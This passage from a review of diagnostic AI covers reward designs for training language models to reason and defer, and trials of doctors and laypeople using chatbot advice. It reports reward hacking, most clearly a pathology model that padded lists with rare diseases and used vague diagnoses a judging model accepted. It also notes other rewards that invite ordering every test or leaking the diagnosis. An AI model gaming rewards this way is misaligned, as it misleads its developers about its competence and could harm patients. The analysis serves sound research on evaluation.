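An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the result reached 74% accuracy on MedR-Bench, an existing test of this kind, up from 51%. Its accuracy on 300 rare-disease cases rose from 46% to 69%. GPT-5.4 scored 81% on MedR-Bench and 82% on the rare-disease cases. The training has no reward for the model to exploit, but the first filter judges each investigation by its outcome, as reviewers of doctors' errors do. An investigation that starts with a lucky guess and never considers alternatives passes because its leading diagnosis is correct throughout. The filter may also reject an investigation in which the leading diagnosis changed for sensible reasons after a misleading test result.

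*TrustMed-RL* pays for evidence directly. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rare-disease cases in which it interviews a patient, orders tests, consults specialists and searches the literature. If c is the share of the case's imaging and other picture-based records for which the model has obtained a specialist's report, then

reward for a right diagnosis = 0.10 + 0.90 × √c

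A correct diagnosis receives a reward of 0.10 if the model has obtained no test reports, 0.55 if it has obtained a quarter of them, and 1 if it has obtained them all. This greatly reduces the reward for a lucky early guess. After reinforcement learning, the model obtained 73.2% of the available test findings, up from 57.1% after imitation alone, and its accuracy rose from 24.7% to 37.1%. GPT-5 got 54.2%.

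However, on an ordinary case, a model still earns a higher reward by guessing than by deferring, since a wrong diagnosis after at least one step of investigation earns 0 and deferring earns −0.05. The formula also gives credit for every report, relevant or not, and has no penalty for ordering tests, so a model can raise its reward by ordering every test before it guesses. The average number of investigation steps rose from 10.2 to 17.8. The model also became worse at noticing when an image showed the wrong part of the body, catching 52.6% of the mix-ups it encountered, down from 73.3%. Two physicians gave 83% of 200 consultations a high score for basing the diagnosis on evidence, but the team had chosen only consultations with an accepted diagnosis.

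Zhan and colleagues also gave some credit to individual steps by comparing how consultations on the same case ended after different decisions at a similar stage. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PCQC*, trained a model to learn from questions it considered but did not ask, as well as those it asked. At a given point in a consultation, their model proposes four questions. A simulated patient answers all four from the case record, and a separate frozen model estimates the probability of the correct diagnosis after each answer. Suppose the man does have an acute coronary syndrome, and the four answers put its probability at 60%, 25%, 20% and 20%. The average is 31%, so training makes the first question more likely and the others less likely, even though the consultation continues with only one of them. The model also receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

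Across four sets of multiple-choice cases, the model averaged 63.1% accuracy, compared with 58.7% for training on final answers alone, and asked 33.1% fewer questions. The best evidence came from MedQA, which Li and colleagues also used to choose which version of the model to test. In the training data, they found possible near-duplicates of 50 cases from three of the four sets.

Asking fewer questions is a doubtful improvement here, because the model asked about 1.5 per consultation before choosing from a list of answers, and its final reward doesn't discourage guessing. The question reward, like the information gain that MoBayes uses, doesn't account for how dangerous each disease is. A model could also learn to ask questions that make the simulated patient reveal too much. The team checked 512 questions and could confirm for only 395 that the patient's answer came from the record, stayed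 within the question and didn't give away the diagnosis. Among those 395, choosing the highest-scoring question still raised later accuracy by 3.5 points over a random choice.

### Whether ranking rewards shorten the differential

A reward for putting the right disease first sounds sensible, but it can conflict with keeping alternatives on the list. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used such a reward to train a model on 959 pathology cases. The model reads the history and microscope findings, lists possible diseases and requests tests. It then gives a final diagnosis when it has the results. If the right disease is at position i on a list of n diseases, the model earns

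e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

A list earns nothing if the correct disease is missing. The setting τ controls how quickly the reward falls as the correct disease appears lower on the list. With τ at 0.8, a list of three diseases earns 0.73 if the correct one is first, 0.21 if it is second and 0.06 if it is third. A list of one earns 1 if it is right.

These amounts add up to 1 however long the list is. The expected reward is therefore a weighted average of the probabilities of the listed diseases, and it can't exceed the highest of them. Suppose the man has a 50% chance of a strain, 30% of reflux and 20% of an acute coronary syndrome. Listing all three in that order earns 0.44 on average, while naming only the strain earns 0.50, so this part of the reward favours leaving the acute coronary syndrome off the list.

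In practice the lists got shorter but didn't collapse. The table compares versions of the reward, with accuracy in percent.

| Reward for the diagnosis | First list includes the right disease | Final diagnosis right | Diseases on first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a hit, otherwise 0 | 62.4 | 31.4 | 9.6 |
| By rank, τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2 | 32.5 | 8.7 |
| By rank, τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2 | 31.6 | 7.3 |
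| By rank, τ = 0.8 at first, 1.5 after test results | 64.8 | 38.2 | 7.4 |

Hua and colleagues chose the last version. Its lists were about two diseases shorter than those produced with the simple reward, but they included the right disease slightly more often. One reason may be a bonus of 0.1 for requesting tests that can distinguish between the listed diseases. In the man's case, the bonus would raise the reward for the three-disease list to 0.54, above the 0.50 for listing the strain alone, if a list of one doesn't also get the bonus. Training may also have ended before the model found the strategy with the highest reward.

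The model found other ways to exploit the reward. It added rare diseases to every list in case one was right, and it used vague categories that the judging model accepted as matches for many diseases. The team added a penalty of 0.3 for diagnoses that contradicted the case. To catch vague diagnoses, they compared each one with the wrong alternatives in the original case report and penalised it if it matched most of them.

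Summing a Brier penalty over every disease would remove the conflict. For the man, stating 50%, 30% and 20% gives an expected penalty of 0.62, while stating 100% for a strain gives 1.00. But the Brier penalty weights all diseases equally, so leaving out a heart attack with a 2% chance would add almost nothing to the expected penalty. To keep dangerous alternatives on the list, a reward would have to weight them by severity, as CaRDI's loss does.

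### Teaching a model to name what is missing

A model could also learn to flag incomplete evidence and explain why it is incomplete. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, fine-tuned four open models on about 17,000 hospital notes to create ConfiDx. In each note, they identified the evidence that met the official criteria for the patient's disease, and they hid some of that evidence in half of the notes. The model learned to give a diagnosis, assess whether the evidence was sufficient and name any unmet criterion. For one patient with acute liver failure, it correctly pointed out that the note didn't rule out earlier cirrhosis.

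Before training, the best of the four models recognised 5.7% of the incomplete notes. After training, the four models recognised between 59% and 66%, but only 21% to 25% of their explanations of the gaps in the notes were correct.

A model that flags every note will catch all the incomplete ones, so the share of flags that are correct matters too. The paper doesn't report this share, but its other scores imply about 70% to 77% when half of all notes were incomplete. For notes from another hospital system, the average scores imply about 67%. For diseases that were absent from training, they imply about 53%, which is hardly better than flagging notes at random. The paper calls the models' robustness on these diseases fair, which seems too favourable.

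Zhou and colleagues also had experts check that hiding evidence did not change the diagnosis. The label therefore means that a note fails to document a criterion, which is different from a doctor being unsure which of two diseases a patient has. A doctor may be sure of a heart attack even though the note omits one formal criterion, and may be unsure about a patient whose note is complete.

### Labels for uncertainty

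To reward a model for waiting at the right time, a developer has to know how uncertain the case was at that moment. These training methods all use substitutes for that information. *TrustMed-RL*, for example, rewards deferral on cases that two sizes of one open model, Qwen3-VL, had failed to solve even with all the evidence and a literature search. Those cases were too hard for the two models, but a doctor might find some of them clear.

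A true label would give the share of similar patients who had each disease. For a man in Lund with a typical history, a clean ECG and a normal first troponin, the share with an acute coronary syndrome was 22%. His own record can't provide this figure because it contains only one outcome. If he turns out to have a muscle strain, a reward based on his record treats that diagnosis as correct from the start, even though sending him home at that point would have been a mistake.

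Proper scoring rules can work without a label giving the right probabilities for each patient, because over many patients the right probabilities score best against the outcomes. But the training data would need to include real patients at every stage, in the proportions in which they seek help, with outcomes for those who went home. Published case reports over-represent rare and surprising diseases, and DoC's training conversations for ambulance calls were synthetic. A Brier reward on such data would teach a model probabilities that are wrong for ordinary patients.

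Developers could also ask several doctors for probabilities after each turn. The clinician in the DoC study did something similar, choosing between DEFER and a diagnosis throughout the 60 calls. Ge and colleagues used those choices only for comparison, and one person's decisions would not show how much doctors disagree about when to commit to a diagnosis.

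## What happens when people act on the advice

Even a model that has learned to wait before diagnosing can help the man with chest pain only through what he or his doctor does next. Suppose a model tells him early in a chat that he has probably pulled a muscle. He may take a painkiller and stay at home, so nobody records the ECG or measures the troponin that could correct the diagnosis. Or he may go to a clinic convinced by the model that he has a strain and give his doctor a history shaped by that belief, talking mostly about moving furniture and leaving out the symptoms in his left arm.

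She may also consult a model herself. If it suggests a strain too, she may take this as confirmation and skip the second troponin test. But a model can also suggest a disease she has missed. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* (Barish, Auerbach and Ranji, 2026) describes a woman with stomach cancer whose doctor is treating her for pneumonia and heart failure. After three days she needs more and more oxygen. A model suggests lung damage from paclitaxel, her cancer drug, which the doctor had not considered, and the patient improves on a steroid. The case illustrates how a model can undo premature closure, but it takes trials to find out how often that happens and how often the advice does harm.

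### Members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study with 1,298 UK adults and registered their analysis plan in advance. Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to a pulmonary embolism, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering for each case. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website.

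When the models worked alone from the full text of a case, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In chats with participants, they mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. These participants named a relevant condition themselves in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high.

Information was therefore lost twice, and the earlier loss came partly from what people typed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the team read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

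For every model, the later loss, between the chat and the participant's answer, was at least as large as the earlier one. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. A model that keeps several diagnoses open does little to protect a patient who can't tell which of them matter.

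Participants chose the right level of care 43.0% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups, and all groups tended to underestimate the urgency. The study therefore found no evidence that chatbots keep more people at home than a web search does. Its findings are limited because the models date from 2024, the participants were not ill, and the conditions were common ones that people may recognise or easily look up. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that alone would not make people describe their symptoms fully or choose better from a list.

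The team also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and their scores on each case had no relation to people's scores. Developers tested systems such as MoBayes and PCQC on simulated patients, so those results may not hold for real people.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE interviewed 100 patients before urgent appointments at a Boston clinic and gave them a list of possible diagnoses. The list included the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's records eight weeks later, in 90% of cases. But the doctors had also received the list before the appointment, so it may have influenced some of those diagnoses. Without a comparison group, the study can't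 show whether the list misled any patients. A supervising doctor also watched every chat and went over it with the patient afterwards to correct errors, which nobody does for people who use a chatbot at home.

### Doctors with a model's help

Most trials with doctors have used written cases as well. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. All could use their normal references, and half could also use GPT-4. The score covered the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to the doctors' scores, although GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group. The trial did not measure why, and *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the proposed explanations, such as poor prompting or doctors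 anchoring on their first ideas, remain untested.

Later trials found larger benefits. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a similar trial that 58 doctors in Pakistan completed in 2025. Those with access to a model scored 27.5 points higher after adjustment. Both groups had taken a course on using AI, so the trial can't show how much the course contributed. The doctors without a model scored far lower than those in Goh's trial, which left more room for improvement. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* also reports a benefit from GPT-4o among 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands.

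*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists in France. Doctors in the AI group answered each case, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 US doctors the cases Goh had used, along with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the doctor's. The table shows the results in percent.

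| Trial | Measure | Without AI | With AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Reasoning score (median) | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | Reasoning score | 42.6 | 71.4 | about 83 |
| Everett and colleagues | Reasoning score | 75 | 82 or 85 | 87 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Right diagnosis among three | 37.2 | 57.5 | 77.1 |

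In every trial the model scored higher alone than doctors did with its help, though in Everett's trial the difference could be due to chance. In the kidney trial, some of the benefit was lost because doctors did not always adopt the model's correct diagnosis. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. After seeing GPT-5's answer, doctors corrected 85 of these but still missed the diagnosis in the other 93.

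Bentegeac and colleagues also report that 1 of 69 right first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. The true risk from a wrong suggestion is probably higher, because 69 is about the number of right first answers in the whole AI group. That count therefore seems to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right and could not have misled anyone.

### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can measure that risk directly by deliberately putting errors into the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. These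 doctors' reasoning scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who got the original advice (an adjusted difference of 14.0 points). Their leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other group (an adjusted difference of 18.3 points).

Those averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the share of correct leading diagnoses on those cases fell by about 37 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the flawed advice was probably larger. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether these doctors did worse than they would have done alone. The advice also contained errors in half the cases, far more than a doctor would expect from a good model.

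The training evidently did not protect these doctors, and it is unclear whether experience would. In the kidney trial, the benefit of AI did not differ significantly with years of practice, but there was only one harmful change of mind, which is too few to show who resists bad advice best.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that a model made by itself. They had 46 dermatology doctors answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them answers from a system called CORA with the sources it cited. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, but gave up their own answer 35% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

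The overall benefit depended on how often only CORA was right (171 decisions) and how often only the doctor was (48). If those numbers had been reversed and the doctors had responded to CORA in the same way, its advice would have corrected about 31 answers and turned about 61 correct answers into wrong ones. A tool that improves doctors' decisions on common diseases could therefore worsen their decisions on diseases where it is less accurate than they are, even if they trust it no more.

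When CORA was wrong and the doctor was right, she abandoned her answer in 15 of 23 cases if she thought at least one cited source supported CORA, but in only 2 of 25 if she saw no support. Chanda and colleagues rightly treat this as a safety risk, but trusting a supported answer was also a sensible policy. In the 144 decisions where a source seemed to support CORA and only one of CORA and the doctor was right, CORA was right in 121. The doctors may also have judged a source as supportive because they already doubted their own answer. Researchers would have to assign the sources at random to separate the effect of the sources from that of existing doubt. Other kinds of explanation may not protect doctors either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered doctors' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

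Misplaced trust does less damage when a model is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested a model that reads tissue images rather than one that gives advice in a chat. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and adopting the error caused harm in 12 of those 120.

### How the advice is presented

Doctors in a study by Everett and colleagues did no better when they committed to their own answer before seeing the model's, although this should make them less likely to anchor on it. One group saw the model's ranked list of five diagnoses before answering. The other group answered first, gave the model their answer along with the case, and then revised it. Doctors who saw the list first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis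 and next steps alone, doctors who saw the list first scored 8.9 points higher.

This is weak evidence against committing first, because the practice should help most when the model is wrong, and this model scored 87% by itself. Nobody in the trial received deliberately flawed advice. The 75% score without AI came from the first answers of the doctors who committed first, so some of their later improvement may have come from looking at the case again. After they saw the model's analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

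Committing to an answer first can also weaken the second opinion. When the model was given the doctor's answer, its list contained all three of her diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. Lopez and colleagues found the same problem, which a doctor can avoid by giving the model only the facts of the case. She might also try less hard if she knows she will get help. In the kidney trial, the AI group's first answers were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI, although neither group had seen a suggestion yet. That gap could also be due to chance differences between the groups.

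None of these trials compared a ranked list with a single answer while keeping everything else the same. The doctors in Everett's trial got a ranked list with arguments for and against each diagnosis, and they scored higher than the doctors in Goh's trial, who used ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases. But Everett's doctors also had more experience with AI, and the model's instructions differed in other ways. Bean's results suggest that a list is less useful to people without medical training, who can't easily judge the arguments.

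The trials did not test the effect of showing probabilities either. People seem to respond to how sure a model sounds, since one of Bean's participants explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A useful experiment would give doctors the same differential with no probabilities, calibrated probabilities or overconfident ones. In some cases the leading diagnosis would be wrong, and the experiment would record whether the doctors still order the test that would reveal the mistake.

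Until such results exist, advice on using these tools is based mostly on reasoning. Barish and colleagues recommend that doctors start with their own diagnosis, then ask for a ranked list of possible diseases, including dangerous ones, with the evidence for and against each. If the model agrees with everything, the doctor should ask it to argue against her leading diagnosis. This should help her reconsider alternatives, but a model will usually produce an argument on request even when the diagnosis is right, so she still has to judge the argument.

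### Evidence from real care

The most encouraging results from real patients come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its AI Consult system uses GPT-4o to check the record during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for an optional warning and red for a warning that the clinician must read before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the system, or about one fewer for every 18 visits. Patients were about as likely to report feeling better whether or not their clinician had the system.

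In a later randomised trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of those whose clinician had AI Consult and in 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, but this could be due to chance. Reviewers again rated the recorded diagnoses as better with the system. Because treatment failed so rarely, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and many wrong diagnoses do no visible harm within two weeks.

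Ignoring good advice was a bigger problem in this trial than following bad advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a safety study in sixteen Kenyan clinics in which 7.8% of visits produced a harmful recommendation. Nearly a third of these recommendations left out a critical diagnosis. Clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 59% of cases, though a follow-up review found no resulting harm to patients.

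A study in Nigeria gives a reason to doubt improvements that reviewers find in written records. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics examined 660 real patients, wrote a plan for each and revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The workers' plans were never used for treatment.

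The feedback led workers to change the diagnosis in 41% of plans, and the workers said it helped them provide better care for 95% of patients. Yet the doctors who had seen the patients found a missing diagnosis in 43% of plans both before and after the feedback. Academic doctors who only read the notes for 59 of the patients found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after the feedback, but the doctors who had examined those patients found no significant improvement. The academics had more training and may have noticed long-term risks that the others missed. But feedback can also make a note more complete and consistent without bringing the diagnosis closer to the patient's disease, and Korom's reviewers had only the notes.

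Laboratory tests, which did not depend on anyone's opinion, found malaria in 2.6% and anaemia in 10.9% of the patients eligible for each test. Before the feedback, the workers planned to test 54% for malaria and only 9% for anaemia. Afterwards, they planned to test 50% and 15%. Planning fewer malaria tests made sense because so few patients had the disease, but almost all the additional anaemia tests were for patients who didn't have anaemia. The share of patients whose anaemia the workers would have missed barely changed, from 10.0% to 9.8%.
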